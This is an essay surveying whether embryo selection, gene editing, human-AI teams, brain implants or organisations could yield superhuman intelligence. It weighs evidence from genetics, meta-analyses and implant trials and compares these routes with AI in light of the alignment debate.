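The two papers hardly disagree about the arithmetic. A spread of 7.5 points is what the formula gives for a score that explains 50 per cent of the variance. Shulman and Bostrom were asking what good predictors might eventually achieve, while Karavani and colleagues were asking what parents could get in 2019. The same formula covers the estimates in between:

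| Variance explained between siblings | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (Karavani and colleagues' predictor) | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 14% (estimated limit within families) | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 33% (an estimate for common variants) | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 50% (Shulman and Bostrom's assumption) | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The 33 per cent figure comes from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis that draws on comparisons between unrelated people. If part of the figure reflects differences between families' homes, the true limit for common variants is lower.

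Parents would get less than these averages because the top-scoring embryo may be damaged in freezing, fail to implant or be miscarried, leaving them with the second or third best. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* included such losses for two real groups of IVF patients, the expected gain fell from 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7. A predictor twice as accurate would raise it only to between 0.8 and 1.4.

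The result for any one child would also be very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues consider average parents who use a much better genetic score, one that explains 15 per cent of the variance in IQ, to choose among 10 embryos. The child's expected IQ is about 106, but the 95 per cent range runs from 88 to 125, and the chance of an IQ below 100 is about one in four. They also studied 28 large families with grown children. In most, the child with the best genetic score for height was not the tallest.

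Small gains in IQ can still matter across a whole population. If everyone's IQ rose by 5 points, the proportion above 145 would nearly triple, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 260. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* says it is unlikely that more than about a tenth of Americans would ever use IVF, and if only a tenth of children gained 5 points, the proportion above 145 would rise by less than a fifth.

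### What companies offer

Several companies now sell embryo scores to parents. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, Heliospect was the first to offer selection specifically for enhancement, with an expected gain of 3 to 7 IQ points, depending mainly on the number of embryos. Even with a score that explained the full 14 per cent, a gain of 7 points would require about 16 embryos.

A rival, Herasight, claims a much better predictor than the one available in 2019. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* gives the company's own figures, an effect of about 0.40 across families and 0.36 within them. Using 0.36 as *r* in the formula gives nearly 6 points for 10 embryos. It also corresponds to 13 per cent of the variance, which is almost the entire limit estimated from family studies. Either Herasight's predictor is close to the best a genetic score can do, or the estimated limit is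 too low. The model is proprietary, so independent tests on siblings would be the best way to find out.

The predictor is less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the research participants. In a sample of Black Americans it was 64 per cent as strong, which would reduce the gain from choosing among 10 embryos to about 4 points. Results may also be disappointing because IVF customers' children will generally grow up in different circumstances from the people whose data produced the score (Turley, 2021).

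Most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, because they also care about other things, as Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight explains in the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*. In the discussion of *The practical guide to superbabies*, a participant describes parents setting minimum standards or weighting several traits in a spreadsheet. Each trait they add reduces the gain in intelligence. Clinics, meanwhile, normally choose the embryos that look most likely to develop.

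Medical societies still oppose routine use of polygenic embryo screening. They have warned that the method isn't ready, and fertility clinics don't offer it as standard care, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, published in September 2026, advises against using it on its own even for disease, partly because nobody has established the long-term effects on children's health. The first child screened this way as an embryo was born in 2020, so direct evidence about adult intelligence is more than a decade away. For now, most of the data in the whole field come from models, as *Foretelling the Future* notes.

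### Many generations in a laboratory

One round of selection can only pick from the combinations that two parents happen to produce. Plant and animal breeders get much larger changes by selecting again in every generation. Carl Shulman proposed in 2009 that laboratories could do the same with human cells, and Shulman and Bostrom later described the procedure:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
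2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which would take six months or less.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make another set of embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large, then implant an embryo.

At six months a generation, ten generations would take five years, instead of about 250 with ordinary human reproduction. The philosopher Robert Sparrow described a very similar process in *In vitro eugenics* (2013). Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a single round of embryo selection would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable "very large changes".

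Their upper figure of 130 points relies on the same optimistic predictor. If scores explain only 14 per cent of the variance, the gain after ten generations would be roughly half that, somewhat under 70 points. That could still put an average family's child in the range of the most intelligent people alive. Starting with exceptional donors would raise the result further.

But a genetic score becomes less reliable as selection continues. Many of the variants it counts have no effect themselves but sit close to others that do. Each generation reshuffles the DNA and separates some of these pairs. Cattle breeders deal with this by measuring new animals and recalculating their scores. A laboratory that bred ten generations of embryos couldn't do the same, because none of them would have grown up to be measured. Its final embryos might have very high scores but develop much less intelligence than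 those scores predict.

The procedure also needs many donors. Otherwise, embryos will inherit two copies of harmful recessive variants, as happens when close relatives have children. With many donors, the resulting child would be only distantly related to any of them. Parents could make the child more closely related to them by crossing the final embryo's cells with their own, but they would lose much of the gain. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guesses that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million.

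The main technical obstacle, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs made this way, but nobody has done it in humans. In 2025 researchers at Oregon Health & Science University instead put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs. About 9 per cent of the 82 resulting eggs developed into early embryos after fertilisation, all with abnormal chromosomes. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg, so the method would not supply the hundreds of eggs that selection needs.

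If researchers learn to make human eggs in large numbers, parents could benefit before anyone attempts selection over several generations. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that choosing from hundreds of embryos could add one or two standard deviations. By the formula above, choosing from 500 embryos would add about 12 points with a score that explained 14 per cent of the variance, and 18 points with one that explained 33 per cent. Two standard deviations therefore looks too optimistic for intelligence.

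### Editing genes

Selection can only use variants that the parents or donors already carry, but editing could add others. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short piece of RNA to guide a protein that cuts a matching stretch of DNA. Newer versions can change a single letter without cutting through both strands.

The number of edits required depends on how many IQ points each one adds. In the simple version of Hsu's model, 30 variants make up one standard deviation, so correcting one harmful variant adds half a point. Ten edits would then match the gain from selecting among 10 embryos, and 180 would add 90 points, taking an average person to six standard deviations above the mean. This estimate is generous because the model attributes all differences to genes and gives every variant the same effect. If the typical edit added a fifth of a point, gaining 90 points would take 450 edits.

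Choosing the right edits is harder than choosing an embryo. A polygenic score works even if the variants it counts don't affect the trait themselves, as long as people tend to inherit them with variants that do. Editing the variants that have no effect would do nothing useful. Geneticists would have to identify the variant that causes the effect in each region, which is hard because people nearly always inherit certain neighbouring variants together, so several often predict the trait about equally well.

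Every edit also carries some risk of damaging DNA elsewhere or deleting more than intended. If each edit had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing serious harm, an embryo would have a 74 per cent chance of avoiding serious harm after 30 edits, but only a 16 per cent chance after 180. Editing may also change some of an embryo's cells and miss others.

Biologists can make many genetic edits in a single animal. In 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a kidney from a pig with 69 edits. However, 59 of those edits disabled copies of the same dormant virus, so the editing tool could use much the same target each time. The company that bred the pig edited cells in a dish, checked them and cloned animals from the successful ones, so it did not have to edit an embryo and hope the edits worked. To do this in people without cloning, biologists would have to turn edited stem cells into eggs or sperm.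 Repeated selection faces the same obstacle, so if one method fails, the other may well fail too.

Editing an adult's genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene editor designed to correct one faulty DNA letter in his liver cells. The tiny fatty particles that carried the editor collect naturally in the liver. Reaching most of a brain's 86 billion neurons is much harder, because the walls of its blood vessels keep out most large molecules, and repeated doses can provoke an immune reaction. Many variants that affect intelligence probably also act while the brain is forming, so editing them in an adult would be too late.

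*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* also considers two methods that avoid piecemeal editing. Cloning requires no knowledge of which genes matter, but it can't improve on the donor's genes. With a heritability of 60 to 80 per cent, a clone of someone six standard deviations above average would be expected to score 3.6 to 4.8 standard deviations above. Chemists could instead build a whole genome from scratch, with any variants they liked, at an estimated cost of up to $1 billion. The most complex organism whose genome they have built so far is yeast, and its genome is about 250 times shorter than ours.

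Laws slow all of this work. British clinics may not select embryos for intelligence. In the United States, Congress has barred regulators since 2015 from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison after he announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. Because of such restrictions, few researchers are collecting the safety data that cautious parents and doctors would want, though the restrictions don't make the biology impossible.

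### How far could genes go?

In Hsu's model, a person with no harmful variants would be about 33 standard deviations above average. Shulman and Bostrom suggested a gain of between 100 and 300 IQ points, or at most 20 standard deviations. Either estimate would put a person above anyone who has ever lived, but both depend on assumptions that may be wrong.

Lower heritability matters less than one might expect. Hsu's maximum of 33 standard deviations applies if genes cause all the variation in intelligence. If they cause only a fraction *h*² of it, the maximum is multiplied by *h*. It would be about 26 standard deviations at 60 per cent heritability and about 12 at 14 per cent, which is still twice as far above average as Hsu's guess for von Neumann.

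A more serious problem, raised by a participant in the *SRG 4* discussion, is that the effect of one variant depends on which others are present. The participant complains that biologists ignore this because separate effects are easier to find. Another replies that adding up the separate effects works well in practice and explains most of the heritability. About 9,500 variants, added together, had accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in height.

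Studies measure a variant's average effect in ordinary people, who carry a mix of favourable and unfavourable variants elsewhere in the genome. Adding these effects together is a good approximation within that range, but it may not be in a genome with thousands of favourable variants, because no study has observed how variants act in that combination. For example, if a hundred variants all strengthen the same weak point in the brain, the first twenty may fix it, and the rest would then have no further effect.

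The evidence on side effects is mixed. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, genetic variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with better health, so modest selection for intelligence might also improve health. However, AFHU, an American organisation that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, notes that the group of genes linked to high IQ is also somewhat linked to anorexia. Selecting for several traits at once would reduce such risks but slow the gain in intelligence.

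Height shows how different the extremes can be from the normal range. Karavani and colleagues use an average of 176 centimetres for men and a standard deviation of 6, so a man 33 standard deviations above average would be 3.74 metres tall. No human skeleton or heart could support a body that tall. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 2.72 metres, or 16 standard deviations above average, because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and died at 22. People can be far taller than usual, but the formula for height also predicts bodies that couldn't function.

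Increasing intelligence might start to cause problems after fewer or more standard deviations than increasing height does. A brain must get enough energy, fit inside a skull and remain mentally stable, though it has no equivalent of the weight that crushed Wadlow's joints. The safest approach would be to increase intelligence a few standard deviations at a time and check the results, but each check would take at least as long as a childhood.

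Even a large gain might fall short of superintelligence. Another participant in the *SRG 4* discussion imagines a person three standard deviations above von Neumann and points out that even this person couldn't be an expert in every field, because study takes time and memory is limited. A thousand such people working together would come closer to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, since they could divide the fields between them. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* summarises his view that biological enhancement alone may produce a weak form of superintelligence.

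## Can tools, implants and organisations make people superhumanly capable?

A genetic enhancement takes a childhood to show results, whereas people can use a new tool immediately. Vinge expected tools and networks to be an easier route than AI to superhuman capability, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building the human half of the system. How capable this approach can make people depends on what they still contribute once the tools are very good.

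### Ashby's amplifier

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked how to build a machine that would do for thought what the steam engine had done for muscle. In his essay "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he noted that a workman may command a thousand horsepower while his muscles supply about a tenth of one. An amplifier with the same ratio, 10,000 to 1, would give an average person "an I.Q of a million". Ashby's design was serious, although the number shouldn't be taken literally.

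Ashby treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. The hard part is rejecting wrong answers, not producing candidates, because even a child doodling symbols will eventually write a correct equation. He measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. If he knows two plumbers and decides to ring Green, he has made a one-bit selection. That choice leads to a much larger selection when his secretary picks Green's number out of 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits because 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000.

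Ashby argued that a designer can build a machine to select things without choosing them himself, just as a gardener who chooses a sieve doesn't choose the stones. He had built a machine that worked this way, the Homeostat, which kept changing its own settings at random until four needles came to rest at the centre. Ashby gave it about 300,000 combinations of settings without working out which would succeed.

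Random trial is too slow for large problems, though. Ashby calculated that 73 bits are enough to specify one short equation. A machine that tested a million candidates a second would take about 300 million years to try every combination of 73 bits. He knew that a search that halved the remaining candidates at each step would need only 73 steps, but someone would have to find a test that works on huge groups of candidates at once. His amplifier is also closer to AI than to intelligence amplification as defined here, because the person states the goal and the machine finds the answer alone.

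### Licklider and Engelbart

The American psychologist Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted the person to stay involved throughout. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech in noise, he spent several hours converting the results to a common measure, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also admitted that he often chose problems by how much clerical work they needed. He proposed that computers should search, calculate and plot, while people set goals, suggested hypotheses and judged the results.

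By Amdahl's law, a computer that reduced the 85 per cent to nothing would have made Licklider about 6.7 times as fast. That is a large gain, but to go beyond it the machine would have to take over some of the remaining 15 per cent, which was the thinking itself. (He had only one subject, and hoped he wasn't typical.)

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart argued that a person's ability to solve problems already belongs to a larger system, which he called H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained. Someone with a normal brain who grew up without cars or telephones can't drive through traffic or ring a colleague, because they lack the rest of the system. Engineers can redesign those other parts much faster than the brain can evolve.

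Engelbart explained how one new tool could raise a person's overall ability. Years before word processors, he imagined a typewriter with a stylus that would copy any passage the writer swept it over. At first this would only save retyping. But writers who could easily rearrange a draft could also put ideas down in any order and sort them out later. They could then keep more elaborate notes and attempt arguments that were previously too tangled to finish. Each new habit would create a use for further tools. Engelbart made the same point in reverse by tying a brick to a pencil. If people had no lighter pen, they would write very little, and their whole intellectual life would be different.

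In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, on-screen editing, linked documents and a screen shared between distant colleagues. Billions of people now use descendants of these inventions to do things their great-grandparents could not. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. That is superhuman compared with unaided people but ordinary compared with other people who have workstations, and a superintelligence would have to exceed both groups.

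Engelbart's "executive capability", the part of his system that decides which step to take next and when, has also changed little. In his day it was almost entirely the person's own habit, strategy and intuition, and a better text editor does little to improve it.

### Human–machine teams in chess

Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to find out whether a person and a strong program could play better than the program alone. In 1998 Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each man used a computer. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines of the time, did badly on its own. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with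 a machine and a good method could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse method, much as Engelbart would have predicted.

That advantage has mostly disappeared. The best programs are now hundreds of Elo points above the world champion, so a player who overrules one is usually making a mistake. People have the best chance of contributing in correspondence chess, where they can use programs and spend days on a move. But nearly all top-level correspondence games now end in draws, so even a player who does add something rarely wins. Open team tournaments have become rare, so there is little direct evidence about the present. The available evidence suggests that people add almost nothing to the strongest programs in a game at normal speed.

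So for a time after machines overtook the chess champion, a team of humans and machines could beat either alone. This period seems to have lasted about ten to twenty years.

### Controlled studies of people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most people had used generative AI, which writes text or makes images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using almost entirely new studies. Both papers give results in standard deviations, using a statistic called Hedges' *g*.

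| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 comparisons from 106 experiments | 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of 0.53 standard deviations lifts an average person to about the 70th percentile of people working alone. AI clearly helps people, but on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

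Two tasks from the 2024 analysis show how this happens. The same research team ran both, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in each:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the mistakes of person and machine were independent, at least one of them would be right about 88 per cent of the time on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds, and a perfect judge of whom to trust would match those scores. People who knew birds came close to theirs. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews couldn't tell when the AI was wrong either, and would have done better to accept its answer every time. Across the 2024 experiments, teams beat the person by 0.46 when the person was the stronger member, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI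 was stronger. As AI improves, it becomes the stronger member on more tasks.

Medicine shows a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In 2024, giving doctors access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In 2025 it improved their decisions about treatment but made them slower. In 2026 doctors did better with AI, whether it gave the first or second opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the last two trials. Expertise doesn't guarantee a gain either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts a trial in which 16 experienced programmers, working on code they knew well, were 19 per cent slower when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, which are now long out of date.

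These averages may understate what people and AI can do together. In most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person had the final say, which is a poor way to divide work. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when each side handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the studies may differ in other ways. People may also need practice at working with a machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found tentative signs of better teamwork where participants learned whether their answers had been right.

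The 2026 figures call for some caution because AI agents found, read and coded the papers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI working alone. Both analyses also exclude jobs that a person can't do without the machine, a gap that Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 work. This matters here because a team would be most likely to outperform both its members on such jobs.

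### What brain implants can do

In all these studies, people read from a screen and type, whereas a brain-computer interface exchanges signals directly with the nervous system. The best-tested kind is the Utah array, a silicon chip about four millimetres across with around a hundred short needles. A surgeon presses it into the surface of the cortex, where each needle picks up the electrical spikes of the few neurons nearest its tip. Other devices lie on the surface of the brain and record the combined activity of many thousands of cells.

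To turn these signals into speech, a typical system works as follows:

1. The patient tries to say a sentence, and the electrodes record activity in the area that controls the mouth and tongue.
2. Many times a second, a neural network estimates which speech sound the patient is attempting.
3. A language model finds the most likely words for that string of sounds.

Teams led by Francis Willett, Sean Metzger and Nicholas Card have published some of the best-known results with paralysed patients.

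| Team | What the patient attempted | Electrodes used | Words a minute | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett, 2021 | Handwriting | 192 | 18 | 6% of letters |
| Willett, 2023 | Speech | 128 | 62 | 24% of words |
| Metzger, 2023 | Speech | 253 | 78 | 25% of words |
| Card, 2024 | Speech | 256 | 32 | 2.5% of words |

Card's patient later used his implant at home for thousands of hours, communicating at about 56 words a minute. Another group has decoded attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard at up to 110 characters a minute, or about 22 words. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, makes an implant with 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads. Roughly twenty people had received it by early 2026. Most of the threads in Neuralink's first patient slipped out of place within weeks, although he could still control a cursor.

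These devices are a huge improvement for someone who can't speak. But ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, so someone who can speak would communicate at about half the speed if they switched to the fastest of these implants.

### Is the link or the brain the bottleneck?

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that a faster link between brain and computer would add little for healthy people. The eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large part of the cortex specialises in interpreting them. People can read only as fast as their brains can make sense of the page. An implant also couldn't simply load a book into memory, because each brain stores what it knows in its own pattern of connections, built up over a lifetime. Since a screen and a keyboard give most of the benefit without surgery, Bostrom saw little reason to risk infection or bleeding in the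 brain.

In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister put a number on the limit. They estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second, and one of their examples is a skilled typist:

- At 120 words a minute and five characters a word, the typist presses 10 keys a second.
- English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information.
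- The total is therefore about 10 bits a second.

Very different activities gave similar figures. To solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, a champion first has to memorise which of 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements it is in. The champion memorised those 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits a second. By contrast, the senses take in around a billion bits a second. By the typist's measure, Metzger's speech implant carries about 6.5 bits a second before accounting for errors. Zheng and Meister suggested that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predicted that his brain would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second through an implant.

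Other neuroscientists object that this figure leaves out most of what brains do. For example, a count of keystrokes misses the constant small corrections a person makes when walking over rough ground. The objection is fair for the brain as a whole, but it matters less for designing better machines or proving theorems, which depend on the kind of deliberate thought Zheng and Meister measured. A low rate of output also doesn't mean that little thought went into it. A physicist may spend ten years working out an equation that takes two seconds to write, and being able to write faster would not shorten that work.

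Musk has replied that people's average output is below one bit a second, since nobody produces 86,400 bits of speech and writing in the 86,400 seconds of a day. He thinks an implant could raise this rate enormously and let people keep up with AI. But people have keyboards within reach all day and leave them idle for most of it, which suggests that they often have nothing ready to send.

Builders of implants also argue that words are a poor summary of thought. Someone who can picture a machine clearly may need an hour to describe it, and an implant might transmit the picture itself. Decoders already learn each patient's own patterns, so the lack of a common format makes this harder but does not rule it out. In the most ambitious version of the argument, a connection that carried enough information would make the computer one more region of the brain. About 200 million nerve fibres already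 join the brain's two halves, which think as one person who does not experience messages passing between them.

That connection has around 200,000 times as many fibres as Neuralink's device has electrodes, and the two halves of the brain developed together. Vinge recognised this difficulty in 1993, when he thought that pushing a grid of receivers into an adult brain "certainly won't do it" and proposed experiments on animal embryos whose brains would develop around the electrodes. If he was right, the strong version of the implant would have to be in place as the brain develops, so its benefits, like those of genetic enhancement, would take a childhood to appear. Nobody has yet shown that an implant makes a healthy adult think better. One clear test would be whether a volunteer with a faster link could exceed 10 bits a second at a task that requires judgment.

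### Groups as a form of intelligence

*The Augmentation System Framework* (1988) quotes Engelbart describing tools, methods and organisational structures as "one big system that augments human capability". He wanted to augment people because he thought the complexity of humanity's problems was growing even faster than its population and output, as he warned in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963). Vinge imagined networks that would turn a team into a "combination organism", with its own rules of order and each member's expertise kept separate from their ego.

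Groups already far outperform individuals at some kinds of work. No single person knows how to make an airliner, from the alloys to the flight software. In 2015 more than 5,000 physicists co-authored one paper on the mass of the Higgs boson. Such projects succeed because people can split them into parts, finish each part separately and check that the parts fit.

In research on the gaps between prime numbers, a large group was excellent at improving an argument whose structure everyone could see, but the new ideas came from individuals. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, found a way to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. An open online collaboration called Polymath then reduced the figure to 4,680, with dozens of mathematicians each tightening a different step. James Maynard, also working alone, found a new method that gave 600, and the group used it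 to reach 246.

In 2019 Lingfei Wu and colleagues analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, and found that large teams tend to develop existing ideas while small teams more often produce work that changes a field's direction. Part of the reason may be that people running large, expensive projects have to choose safer goals. But some problems are hard to divide because one mind has to hold all the pieces at once to see how they fit.

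In another example, Kasparov played a chess game in 1999 against a team of more than 50,000 people from around the world, who discussed each position online and voted on every move. Strong young players advised the team, and computers helped check its analysis. Kasparov won after 62 moves, though he found the game exhausting. A vote can pick a good move, but the majority may switch to a different plan from one day to the next.

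Communication gets harder as a group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a thousand people form 499,500. Firms deal with this through managers, who pass summaries up and instructions down, but every summary loses some information. Better tools would reduce the loss. They might also improve how members work together, which seems to matter in its own right. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues found that some small groups did consistently better than others across many tasks, and that members' individual intelligence predicted this only weakly. Later researchers disagreed about how weak that link is. Even a perfectly run group needs someone who can understand the parts of a problem that can't be divided among its members, and organising the group differently doesn't make that person more intelligent.

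### When is the person only an attachment?

Licklider noticed in 1960 that in some large military systems, the people "are there more to help than to be helped". Engineers had set out to automate everything, and operators did whatever had proved too hard to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and did not count them as symbiosis. He also expected machines to do most of the thinking eventually, after a period of partnership that he wrote might last 15 years, or 10, or 500.

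One way to tell the two cases apart is to remove the person and see how much worse the system does. Without the bird-watchers, accuracy on the photographs would drop from 90 to 73 per cent, so the machine was helping people who knew the subject. Accuracy on the hotel reviews would rise without the people who judged them. Removing a grandmaster who approves every move of a modern chess program would not change the result.

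People who only set the goal are a harder case. A director who chooses between two plans contributes one bit, but that choice may decide everything that follows, so a person could direct a superhuman system just as Ashby directed his secretary. But the director also has to understand the plans. If a thousand AI agents each write as fast as one person can read, the person can read at most one word in a thousand. Either the agents wait for approval, which slows the whole system to human speed, or the person approves work without reading it. In the second case the system may well be superhuman, but it would be just as capable without the person, because its ability comes from the AI.

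## Which of these routes goes furthest, and which comes first?

A tool that does most of the thinking is hard to tell apart from AI. The other routes differ more clearly in what they could achieve and how long each new attempt takes. The sums and staff numbers below are rough, and nobody seems to have published totals for biological enhancement.

| Route | How far it could go | One round of improvement | What is missing | Money and people |
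|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Full superintelligence | A few months per model | Judgment, and reliability on long, open-ended work | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year; at least tens of thousands of researchers |
| Whole brain emulation | Superintelligence through speed and copying, perhaps also editing | Probably decades for the first, then days or weeks to alter and test a copy | A complete scan, the rules of learning, and a way to infer how neurons behave | Tens of millions of dollars a year; fewer than 500 people |
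| Biological enhancement | People beyond anyone alive, perhaps a weak superintelligence as a group | 20–25 years | Human eggs from stem cells, knowledge of which variants matter, safety data | No known total; a few small companies |
| Tools and implants | Far beyond unaided people, but superintelligence only if the machine does most of the thinking | Months for software, years for implants | A way around the slow human part | A huge software industry; Neuralink alone has raised over $1 billion |

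AI can probably go furthest because nothing fixes its design in advance, whereas an emulation starts with the layout of a human brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this would limit how intelligent an emulation could become and how quickly it could improve. Its owners could rewrite it piece by piece, but after enough rewriting it would no longer be a copy of a brain, and people would call it AI.

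Biological enhancement is slow even if each step is large. A participant in the discussion of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that an enhanced person born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. If each generation took 25 years and were twice as able as the last, on some suitable scale, AI developers who released a model every six months could keep pace by making each one 1.4 per cent better than the one before. They can also withdraw a bad model within days, whereas a person has to live with a genetic mistake.

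AI is ahead of brain emulation partly because the world spends something like ten thousand times as much on it. Slow progress in emulation is therefore weak evidence that emulation is the harder problem. But investors had a reason to choose AI, because companies can sell even a mediocre language model, whereas a partial brain scan has very little commercial value.

### Vinge's easier road

In 1993 Vinge thought amplification was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman ability than pure AI, because it would build on working minds, whereas AI developers would first have to find out what minds are. In the original conference version of his paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he added that the internet and its users might reach superhuman ability first. He thought computer systems were already so complicated that they would break down without the advice their managers got from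 Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

Vinge called for interfaces that would free people from sitting in front of a computer, and billions now carry one in their pocket. But smartphones and the internet have not produced a superhuman intellect, and AI has come much closer.

One reason is that AI developers did not have to find out what minds are. They train models to do things nobody knows how to write down as rules. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom similarly listed "brute force" as one possible path to AI and thought massive hardware could partly substitute for mathematical insight.

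A working mind is also harder to build on than Vinge's argument suggests. Nobody can add a layer to a person's cortex, test a thousand variants overnight, or restore yesterday's version when a change goes wrong. Tools avoid these problems by leaving the brain as it is. That made them quick to develop, but it also makes the person the slowest part of the system as the tools improve.

Vinge offered a precedent from biology, the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to crystals that grew and copied themselves. If Cairns-Smith was right, the precedent is not encouraging for people, because the organic molecules eventually took over and no longer needed the crystals.

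Vinge's claim has had a fair test for tools and networks, where it looks wrong so far, although his deadline for superhuman intelligence is 2030. It remains largely untested for deeper changes to the brain. In 2025 a Harvard team did something like the embryo experiments he had proposed, growing soft electrodes into the brains of tadpoles, but used them to record activity, not to make the animals cleverer. Nobody has tried repeated embryo selection in humans.

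Vinge later put less hope in biology, writing in notes for a talk that in this context "biological life doesn't have legs" (Vinge, 2010). He still expected a great deal from networks of people and computers, but thought the machines had much more room to grow because the number of people could never exceed a few billion.

### Bostrom's ranking, and the case for enhancing people first

Bostrom thought AI and emulation were the two routes that could lead to full superintelligence. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he thought biological enhancement might produce a weak form and brain implants would probably produce neither the weak nor the full form. However, *SRG 4* reports that he thought the path to AI was less clear and might involve sudden jumps, whereas emulation and biological enhancement were both likely to succeed after enough gradual progress with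 existing technologies. Since then, AI has advanced the fastest, and much of its progress has been gradual.

Researchers disagreed about emulation at the time. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose more than one. Emulation was chosen by 46 per cent of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence and 0 per cent of the most cited authors in AI (*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*).

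Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that enhancing people before building superintelligent machines was perhaps the most attractive path. He did not think enhanced people could keep up with machines, because the physical limits of computers are far beyond those of any cortex. He expected enhanced people to bring about superintelligent machines sooner, but also to manage their arrival more competently.

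Yudkowsky is now the best-known supporter of enhancing people first. His argument concerns the alignment problem, how to make a powerful AI pursue the goals its makers intend. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for his and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might be able to solve it. They might be much better at noticing their own mistakes, and would have ordinary human motives. Another page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that if smarter people advanced science and medicine very quickly, there would be less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

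Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether this would work. They also think the enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so AI companies would have to stop first. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another supporter, likewise writes in an online *FAQ* that if human-level AI arrives within a decade or two, brilliant people born today will still be children or will have barely started work. He admits in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that he favours enhancement partly because Yudkowsky does, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

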